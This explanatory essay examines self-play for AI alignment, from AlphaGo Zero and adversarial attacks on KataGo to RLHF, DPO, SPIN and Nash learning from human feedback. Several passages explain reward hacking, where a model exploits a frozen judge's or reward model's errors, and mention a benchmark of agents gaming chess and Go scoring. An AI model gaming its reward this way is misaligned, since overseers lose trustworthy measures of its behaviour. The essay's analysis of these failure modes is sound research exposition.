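# Self-play for AI alignment when no rule says who won

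## What does a board game give self-play that a question about values does not?

Self-play trains an AI system by using the system itself, or an earlier version of it, as its opponent, partner or point of comparison. The idea comes from games. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing itself in the 1990s, and *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces the method from there to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some hope to use it for alignment, which means getting a model to act on good values and do what people want.

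Human judgements are slow to collect, expensive and sometimes wrong, and a model that learns only from them may never surpass them. A program that plays itself makes its own practice material, but it needs a way to tell a win from a loss. Chess and Go have a *win condition*, a fixed rule that decides the outcome no matter what the players argue. Questions about what is good or helpful have none, so every method uses a *stand-in*, such as human examples, a second model or the model's own opinion. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most existing self-play work targets code and mathematics, where a program can check the result, so it avoids this problem.

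### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero began in 2017 with random play and no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it did this.

A single neural network takes a board position $s$ and gives two outputs. One is $p$, a probability for each possible move. The other is $v$, an estimate of the result for the player to move, where −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win. The program does not play straight from $p$. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, 1,600 simulated lines of play, and at each step of each line it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

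$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ counts visits, and $k$ sets how much the search explores. The search visits high-probability moves early and returns more often to moves that turn out well. The visit counts then become a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favor much stronger moves than $p$ does because the search has looked ahead.

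The program plays both sides this way until both pass, one side resigns, or the game reaches its limit of 722 moves. Then the rules of Go give the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The term with $z$ pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The term with $\pi$ pulls the raw move probabilities towards the searched ones, and the last term keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets.

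In that formula, $p$ and $v$ are the program's own outputs, and its search computes $\pi$ from them. The only outside information comes from the rules, which supply $z$ and also score any simulated line that reaches the end of a game. Resigning saves computing time, but it ends the game on the program's estimate instead of the rules. The designers therefore switched resignation off in a tenth of the games, played those to the end, and set the threshold so that under 5% of resignations threw away a winnable game.

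Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent, the conventional engine Stockfish, examined 70 million.

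### What the rules were doing

The rules gave this loop an indisputable score, based on the result of the game and not the elegance of the moves. Even Go needed a careful choice of rules. Silver and colleagues trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a fully formal version, because the human versions do not define a score if play stops before the borders are settled. A formal rule also helps only while the players cannot access the software that applies it. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for reward gaming in AI agents, includes chess and Go games in which the agent can open files and send requests to other software. It keeps the Go engine and the reference moves outside the files the agent can see.

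The rules also let the program play against a copy of itself, which is always a well-matched opponent. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which losing moves were worse. AlphaGo Zero played against its own best version so far, and a new version took over only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game match.

Finally, the definition of winning stayed the same throughout training, so everything else was free to change. After about 10 hours AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was one that human professionals often play, and later it dropped that for a new variation. For the question of values, these reversals are more interesting than the final playing strength because they show that results the program did not control could overturn a settled preference.

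### What an equilibrium guarantees

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Write $u(x,y)$ for the first player's average score when strategy $x$ meets strategy $y$. By the minimax theorem, once players may randomise,

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = V.$$

A pair of strategies that achieves $V$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time. A player who plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least $V$ on average against any opponent. In a symmetric game $V$ is zero, so that player never loses in the long run. Drabent points out in *Beyond Zero-Sum* that all equilibria of such games have the same value and their strategies are interchangeable, so any equilibrium will do.

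That is only a guarantee against losing. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built superhuman poker programs, explained its limits in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. An equilibrium poker player will not lose on average, but it wins less money from a weak opponent than a player who exploits the opponent's habits. An equilibrium also doesn't ensure that the game trains useful skills. Suppose one copy of a model sets mathematics problems, another solves them, and the winner gets a point. The setter can win by asking for 30-digit multiplications, and neither copy gets better at mathematics in any way that matters. Notes on a later talk by Brown, *Lecture 06* (2025), say that people's intuitions about self-play are overfit to games like Go and chess.

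Real self-play training can also fall short of what the theorem guarantees. Brown told Latent Space that self-play in these games is guaranteed to converge to the minimax policy, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the proofs cover idealised versions of self-play. They froze a copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring.

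Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human amateurs beat this adversary easily. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture.

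The obvious remedy is to train on the attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo after its developer had added such positions to its self-play. It no longer lost to the original adversary, but after some further training the adversary won 92% of games. Even after nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, a fresh adversary trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games. Replacing the network's architecture failed too. Tseng and colleagues therefore named self-play itself as a likely cause, since it does little to make a program explore when the only opponent has the same strength and reasoning. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a smaller result consistent with this. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, agents closely matched head to head came out 28 points apart against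 a learner trained to exploit them, though there was only one run per defence.

Scoring by the rules of Go corrected KataGo's judgement in the positions its training games reached, but those games seldom or never reached the positions where its judgement was bad. These failures came from that gap in the training games, not from the scoring.

### A question with no final count

Suppose a friend has spent six years on a novel and asks whether it is ready for publishers, and it is not. A language model drafts two replies. One says plainly that the book does not work and explains why. The other praises the prose and suggests another draft. Unlike in a board game, no rule determines which reply wins.

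Two of the things that Go supplied, a matched opponent and a fixed target, are easy to reproduce for a question about values. Developers can get a matched opponent by drawing both replies from the same model, or by taking one from last month's version. They can fix the target by writing the criterion down once, or by training a judge once and then freezing it (no longer updating it).

Go players who disagree about the score can count the board. Two people who disagree about which reply was better might agree on every fact, including how the friend felt, what the publishers wrote back and whether the friendship lasted, and still disagree about how much each fact should count.

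A measurable outcome, such as whether the friend is glad of the reply a year later, could serve as the win condition. But somebody has to choose that outcome, and a model trained on it would get good at making the friend glad, which is the same as giving good replies only if the choice was right. Some parts of the problem can be checked, such as whether the reply contains a false statement about the manuscript, and this narrows the gap between values and board games. The rest remains difficult even if values are not subjective, because a correct answer about the novel can't be used to score a game unless some procedure can determine it.

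Freezing a judge keeps its standard from changing during training but doesn't correct its errors. In the Go attacks, KataGo was a fixed network, and the adversary was free to search for positions that it misjudged. A model trained against a frozen judge can find and exploit the judge's errors in the same way. The final count in Go exposed KataGo's mistakes, but when the judge's verdict is itself the score, its mistakes are recorded as wins for the model.

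### Christiano's analogy

Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October 2017. The next day Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training from human feedback, called it a proof of concept for "a promising alignment strategy" in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

Christiano's strategy starts with a weak policy (the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers). *Amplification* means calling the policy many times to reach a better answer than a single call gives, for example by splitting a question into parts or thinking for longer. The policy is then trained to give the better answer directly, and the two steps repeat. In AlphaGo Zero, the network is the weak policy and the tree search is the amplification.

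This was attractive for alignment because it seemed to avoid the need for a reward function. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to raise a numerical reward, needs a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about, and nobody knows how to get one. Christiano proposed looking instead for a way to improve a policy while preserving its alignment, and applying it repeatedly. Tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but letting the policy think longer might, provided the starting policy is already close to aligned.

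Charlie Steiner commented under a later repost that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Even random play produces a winner. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

In terms of the training formula, that concession means amplification keeps the term that pulls $p$ towards $\pi$ and drops the term with $z$. But search improved on $p$ largely because $v$ had learned from real results. Without $z$, someone has to show by other means that thinking longer makes a policy's values better, when it might only make them more consistent.

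### Where language models get their score

The usual answer is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives it three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The reward model is also called a *preference model*, because it learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Lecture slides from McGill University give the standard loss. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces

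$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The policy $\pi$ (here the language model, no longer the search) then learns to raise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its distribution of answers away from that of a reference model, usually the model from before this stage. This limits how far training can go wrong, but it doesn't measure whether the reference model's values were any good.

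*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) keeps the same structure but replaces the human raters with an AI judge. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the preference loss and trains the policy directly on the pairs. These methods become self-play only when the answers being compared come from the policy or its earlier versions.

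All of them are open to *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM* describes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that shows the contrast with Go, in which AlphaGo is trained with RLHF. People would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they prefer, about 100,000 times, and a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check". AlphaGo would then train to reach boards that the reward model rates highly. It would learn which positions look good to the raters, and it would also learn the reward model's mistakes.

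### Telling improvement from entrenchment

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind describes the general problem in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He imagines a closed system containing a learning agent, with an observer outside who assesses the agent's performance. The observer's verdict cannot enter the system, so the agent has to learn from internal proxies. Reinforcement learning cannot correct a faulty proxy, because "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". Schaul found no feedback in current language-model training that would suffice. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but asking for them brings in input from outside the system. Storing them in a reward model keeps the system closed, but the reward model is a proxy that the agent can exploit.

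This suggests a working test for any method said to improve a model's values by self-play. An evaluator states the standard that "better" refers to, measures the model against it with something outside the training loop, and checks whether training could have reversed a preference the model had at the start. *Improvement* is movement towards the standard on the outside measure. *Entrenchment* is growing confidence in preferences the model already had, with no check that could have reversed them.

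Some invented numbers for the novelist's friend illustrate the last question. The reference model gives the comforting reply 60% of the time and the candid one 40%. The judge scores comfort one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. By the formula for the best policy, the odds in favour of comfort rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises its share from 60% to 92%. A second round, with the result as the new reference, raises it to 99%, which would look like steady progress on a graph. If the judge had scored candour one point higher instead, the first round would have cut the comforting reply to 17%. The direction of change therefore depends on the judge, and a judge that always shares the model's preferences can never reverse them. Because a bad judge can reverse a good preference, reversal alone proves little, and the test also needs a standard and an outside measure.

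AlphaGo Zero passes this test. Its standard was winning, measured in matches against other programs, and during training it dropped corner sequences it had earlier preferred. KataGo passed the same kind of test for years but still had the weakness that Wang and colleagues found, so the reliability of an outside measure depends on how thoroughly it tests for failures.

Self-play for language models depends on what replaces the rules of a board game. *SPADE* describes several options. SPIN trains a model to tell its own outputs from human demonstrations, self-rewarding models judge their own answers, and Adversarial Taboo is a zero-sum word game. Other methods set an attacker against a defender and use a safety classifier to decide whether an answer was harmful, or have two copies of a model debate before a judge. The algorithm in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) needs no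 training data, but it still takes a reward function as an input.

| Method | Opponent or comparison | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | The program's own best or latest version | The rules of the game, a true win condition |
| SPIN | The model's own earlier answers | Human demonstrations |
| RLHF with self-play | Other answers from the same policy | A preference model trained on human comparisons |
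| RLAIF with self-play | Other answers from the same policy | An AI judge |
| Adversarial Taboo | A copy in the opposing role | A rule about a secret word |
| Attacker-defender training | A copy that writes harmful requests | A safety classifier |
| Debate | A copy that argues the other side | A human or AI judge |
| Self-rewarding models | The model's own other answers | The model's own scores |

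## What happens when a model competes with its own earlier answers?

The simplest substitute for a win condition is a set of good answers that somebody has already written. Developers normally use such demonstrations for *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability a model gives to each demonstrated answer. SFT improves a model only up to a point. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took a model that had already gone through SFT and trained it again on the same data. Its average benchmark score fell from 58.14 to 57.23, even though its answers were still worse than the demonstrations.

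Their method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), gets more out of the same demonstrations by pairing each one with the model's own answer to the same prompt. One prompt asks how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The demonstration includes a caveat about having no current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The model answered that 55% go by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot, figures it probably made up. More SFT would only train the model on the demonstration again. SPIN trains it to favour the demonstration over its own answer, so it also learns to stop giving answers like its own.

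### The game and its loss

Both players are versions of the same language model. The opponent is the version from the previous round, $\pi_t$, and it writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt $x$ in the dataset. The main player has to tell $y'$ from the demonstrated answer $y$, so it gives each answer a score $f$, and training widens the gap $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$. The opponent's next version should then write answers that score highly without moving too far from $\pi_t$, which is the KL-penalised objective of RLHF with $f$ in place of the reward.

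Chen and colleagues take the same step as DPO and write $f$ as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$, so an answer scores well if the new model gives it a higher probability than the old one did. One network can therefore play both parts, and training the main player also produces the next opponent. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

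Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and pairs of answers. The function $\ell$ falls as the gap between the two scores grows and then flattens out, so the model gains little from widening a gap that is already large. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the old one. At the end of the round, $\pi_\theta$ becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, which writes new answers for the next round.

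This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. DPO needs someone to judge which of two answers is better, and it normally runs once on a fixed set of pairs. SPIN doesn't need these judgments because it always treats the demonstration as the preferred answer, and the model generates new rejected answers each round.

SPIN also resembles a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator produces fakes and a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. The generator and discriminator are usually separate networks, whereas SPIN uses the current and an earlier version of the same network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics in which a learner copies an expert while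 a second player tries to tell the two apart. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, also treat SPIN as imitation, connecting it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

### Why training stops at the data

Suppose the network is flexible enough to reproduce $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of the demonstrated answers. Chen and colleagues prove that if $\pi_t$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, no other model has a lower loss, so training stops. Otherwise, for some choice of $\beta$, another model has a lower loss and training continues.

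The first half follows from symmetry. When the model matches the data, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so for every pair with a gap of $z$ there is an equally likely pair with a gap of $-z$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$. If the model stays as it is, every gap is zero and the loss is $\ell(0)$, so no change can lower it.

For the second half, consider a jump straight to $p_{\text{data}}$. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the loss after this jump starts at $\ell(0)$ and changes at the rate

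$$\ell'(0)\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|p_{\text{data}})\right].$$

The slope $\ell'(0)$ is negative, and the bracket is positive whenever the two distributions differ. In that case, the jump lowers the loss if $\beta$ is small enough.

The proof doesn't require the demonstrations to be good. If salespeople had written them, the proof would still hold and the model would end up answering like a salesperson. The demonstrations determine the result of every comparison and the model cannot change them, so they play the same role as the rules in Go. But once a SPIN model matches the demonstrations, it has nothing left to gain, whereas a Go program that catches up with its opponent has a harder game to play next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and they suggest getting past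 it with a target that changes over time.

Like SPIN, SFT aims to match the demonstrators' distribution. Zeng and colleagues note that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. SPIN can get closer to the demonstrators than SFT does in practice, but its theorem gives no reason to expect it to surpass them.

### A worked example with two answers

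Take the friend's unpublishable novel again, with a candid reply A and a flattering reply B. The model starts by giving A 40% of the time. Across many prompts like this one, the demonstrators gave A 70% of the time. Each training pair takes one reply from the demonstrators and one from the model, which leads to these proportions:

| Model's share of A | Demonstrator A, model B (pushes towards A) | Demonstrator B, model A (pushes towards B) | Same reply twice (no push) |
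|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 70% | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| 90% | 7% | 27% | 66% |

At 40%, pushes towards candour outnumber pushes away from it by more than three to one. The two balance at 70%, so the model stays there.

Chen and colleagues also derive the size of each step. If a round finds the exact minimum of the loss,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

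With $\beta = 1$ the share of candid replies reaches 70% in one round. With $\beta = 2$ each round halves the remaining distance in log-odds, so the share goes from 40% to 55.5%, 63.0%, 66.6% and so on towards 70%. A very small $\beta$ overshoots. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used in their early rounds, a fully optimised step would take the share past 99.99%, and the next would swing it back even further. They trained for only two passes over the data per round at a low learning rate, so their updates presumably stopped far short of full optimisation.

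In this example, SPIN changes the model from flattering most of the time to being candid most of the time. But SPIN also trains the model to flatter the remaining 30% of the time, because whenever a demonstrator flattered and the model was candid, training makes the candid reply less likely.

A model that started at 90% candour would get worse. With $\beta = 2$, one round would lower its candour to 82%, and later rounds would bring it closer to 70%.

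Changing the measure of distance does not solve this. Zeng and colleagues describe methods that minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction. When a model can't match the data exactly, these methods tend to concentrate on common answers and drop rare ones. That might remove the flattery here, but only because it is rare. If only 30% of the demonstrations had been candid, the same methods would drop the candour instead.

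### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT on the UltraChat200k dataset. They took 50,000 prompts from that dataset and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they combined the newest model answers with those from the round before. The model's average score on six benchmarks from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after the first round, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 after the next three.

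The largest gains were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, where it rose from 43.73 to 54.90. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.92 to 59.99. A version of the same starting model trained by DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 averaged 61.31, which SPIN overtook in its second round without using any comparisons. Renewing the opponent also mattered, because extra passes over the first round's answers never matched the results of a second round.

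The paper calls the demonstrations human, but UltraChat's makers generated its dialogues with OpenAI's Turbo models. At best, then, the model in these experiments could learn to match another company's chatbot. Some of the sample answers suggest that it learned to sound like that chatbot before it learned to be as cautious. In one example, the user asks how Horsham's economy compares with those of nearby towns. In the demonstration, the chatbot replies that it has no current data and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds, the SPIN model's answer also began with a disclaimer that it lacked recent data, but then gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year for Horsham and attributed it to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC.

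### What later work changed

Later researchers found SPIN less steady than the original results suggest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, ran it for five rounds starting from the base Mistral model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, also ran it for five rounds, but started from the Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues had used. Both studies averaged scores across ten tests. The three studies used different sets of tests, so the scores in this table can be compared only within a row.

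| Average score with SPIN | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| *SPACE* | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

In both reruns, the score peaks in the third round and then declines. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for their last two rounds and raised $\beta$ to 5 for the final one, which may partly explain why their curve is smoother. In the Zephyr rerun, SPIN's best score with 50,000 demonstrations (41.14) beat SFT on the same number (40.65) but not SFT on the full 200,000 (42.01).

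Both papers attribute the problem to the loss function, which depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero whatever the model does, so the pair gives training no direction. In the two-answer example, 42% of pairs still differ at the end, and these keep the model from drifting. If every pair were identical, the loss would no longer prevent drift.

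A second problem has more to do with values. The gap between the two scores can widen even while both fall. *SPACE* reports that the demonstrations became less probable as training went on, but the probability of the model's own answers fell faster. The lost probability must have gone to answers that were in neither set. So although the theorem describes a model moving towards its demonstrators, real training can also move it towards text that nobody has looked at.

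*SPACE* scores each answer separately, raising the scores of the demonstrations and lowering those of the model's attempts. Trained this way, the base Mistral model improved its benchmark score in every round, reaching 52.43. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds a third answer, written by the model as it was before the first round, and trains the current model to rank the demonstration above its latest attempt and the latest attempt above the original one. The Zephyr model reached 43.47 with this method. The extra comparison assumes that later answers are better than the first ones, which is true only if the demonstrations were worth imitating. *SPACE* proves that its best solution is again $p_{\text{data}}$ and that a model that reaches it stays there. The method makes training more stable, but the demonstrations still limit how good the model can become.

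Li and colleagues limit how large the scores can grow, and prove that the resulting game approaches its equilibrium. The proof covers an average over all versions of the model, but developers use the last one. Li and colleagues also tried SPIN on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, again with UltraChat demonstrations. After three rounds, its MMLU score went from 77.97 to 77.96, and its score on a set of science questions went from 58.70 to 59.80. Their own method reached 78.08 and 60.23. The gains may be small because chat data doesn't teach much science to any model, or because a strong model has little left to learn from an older chatbot's answers.

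### DRIFT

SPIN treats each answer as a whole, even if most of it is already right. *DRIFT*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Liao, Song and Lu, removes the words that the model's answer shares with the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration reads "The book is not ready for publishers because the plot stalls" and the model writes "The book is almost ready for publishers because the plot moves". The method finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both and masks it. The SPIN loss then applies only to the remaining words, "not" and "stalls" in the demonstration and "almost" and "moves" in the model's answer. A second loss raises the probability of each word in the demonstration at the position where that probability is already highest, so the model gets some credit for the right word in the wrong place.

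Two models were trained on summarisation and scored with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 44.00 to 48.74 in four rounds, while SPIN peaked at 46.14 and then fell to 44.86. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 45.15 to 55.04. The Qwen model's first-round score was 47.29 with the masking and 46.49 without it.

Masking could be useful for questions about values, since a candid reply and a flattering one may differ by only a few words. But the demonstration still determines which of those words count as right, and Liao and colleagues prove only that training settles when the unmasked parts match. ROUGE also measures resemblance to a reference, so a high score shows successful imitation whether or not the reference was good.

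Their results also cast doubt on the 11-point TruthfulQA gain in the original SPIN experiments, the gain that looked most like a model learning a value. The Llama model gained almost as much, from 32.93 to 43.70, after training only on summaries. The Qwen model gained less than a point. A higher TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned honesty from its demonstrators.

### Whose values the model learns

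SPIN does better on the test for entrenchment than a method in which the model judges itself, because its demonstrations come from outside the model and can overturn a preference the model started with. In theory, SPIN moves the model towards answering as the demonstrators would, but this improves its honesty or kindness only where the demonstrators were more honest or kinder than the model. None of these studies measured values directly. They tested mathematics, knowledge, common sense, following instructions and summarising, and TruthfulQA came closest to a test of values.

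Zeng and colleagues consider it reasonable to always treat the demonstration as the winner because they assume the experts' answers are of high quality. Li and colleagues point out that for a fair number of prompts, the demonstration may be no better than the model's own answer, or partly worse. Limiting the size of the scores reduces the damage from such a pair, but the demonstration still counts as the winner even when it is worse. This will matter more as models improve, because their answers will more often be better than the demonstrations.

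Developers would benefit from knowing what a set of demonstrations rewards before training on it. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn an explicit reward from demonstrations alone, using a small set of readable features that separate the demonstrations from the model's own samples. If one of those features tracked flattery, a developer could in principle notice and remove it. They also trained a single model to adapt its answers to different audiences' preferences, which shows how closely this kind of training follows whoever supplies the examples.

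Someone would still have to recognise the flattery as a fault before it could be removed. SPIN always treats the demonstrator's answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is better, because it never compares their quality. A method can train a model to surpass its demonstrators only if it has a judge that can sometimes prefer the model's answer.

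## What happens when a preference model decides who wins?

A preference model can judge who wins because it compares two answers without regard to which came from the model in training. Since late 2023, researchers have used preference models to turn alignment into a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and its payoff is the probability that its answer beats the other's.

### Why one score per answer can fail

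In ordinary RLHF, the preference model reads one answer at a time and gives it a score $r$. It predicts comparisons with the *Bradley-Terry model*,

$$P(y \succ y'|x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where the left-hand side is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. DPO makes the same assumption. The scores put all the answers to a prompt in a single order, but a group of people may not have one.

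Take the friend's unpublishable novel again, and add a third reply that gives no verdict and asks what the friend hopes to get out of publishing. Suppose the raters fall into three equal groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Candid | Flattering | Questioning |
| One third | Flattering | Questioning | Candid |
| One third | Questioning | Candid | Flattering |

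Two thirds of the raters prefer the candid reply to the flattering one, two thirds prefer the flattering reply to the questioning one, and two thirds prefer the questioning reply to the candid one. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which social-choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't match all three majority preferences, because a majority prefers some other reply to whichever one scores highest.

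Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward model can match every majority verdict if and only if those verdicts contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With three answers and a random mix of rankings in the population, they found a cycle about 6% of the time. The probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

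The second result depends on how the raters form their rankings. In its more general version, each answer has a weight $\lambda$, and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. A rater then puts answer $i$ above answer $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r = \log\lambda$. With enough raters, the majority would follow the weights, and cycles could occur only among answers of equal weight. The cycles in the theorem appear because a fixed number of raters rank more and more answers. Such cycles are a problem for datasets with few raters, but they are weak evidence that a whole population's values are cyclic.

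Near-ties give a second reason to avoid single scores. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes two options that each satisfy half the population. A small error in training can give one a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximises this reward will choose that option almost every time.

### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, used a preference model that reads both answers together and outputs $P(y \succ y'|x)$ directly, so it can represent a cycle. Averaging over prompts and over the answers that two policies give yields $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the rate at which policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$. The aim is to find

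$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum. The game is also symmetric, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Social-choice theorists have studied this solution since the 1960s under the name *minimax winner*.

Swamy and colleagues proved that training a single policy against itself is enough to find the minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If two identical copies of a policy learn by playing each other, each faces the mirror image of the other's situation, so both make the same update and stay identical. Training one copy against itself therefore gives the same result without storing a second model.

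The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. On a problem with three options and cyclic preferences, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a reward model usually produced a policy that chose a single option. Self-play did less well when the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random. In some environments it then did noticeably worse than training on a reward model, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

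### A cycle and a majority

Suppose the candid reply beats the flattering one 60% of the time, flattering beats questioning 60% of the time, and questioning beats candid 60% of the time. A policy that always gave the candid reply would lose 60% of its comparisons to one that always asked questions. The equilibrium gives each reply a third of the time. Against that mixture any single reply wins

$$\tfrac13(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5,$$

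so no opponent can do better than break even.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a diverse population better than a single answer does. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common. If one type goes from slightly rarer than the others to slightly more common, a policy that maximises reward switches from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium policy still gives each answer about a third of the time.

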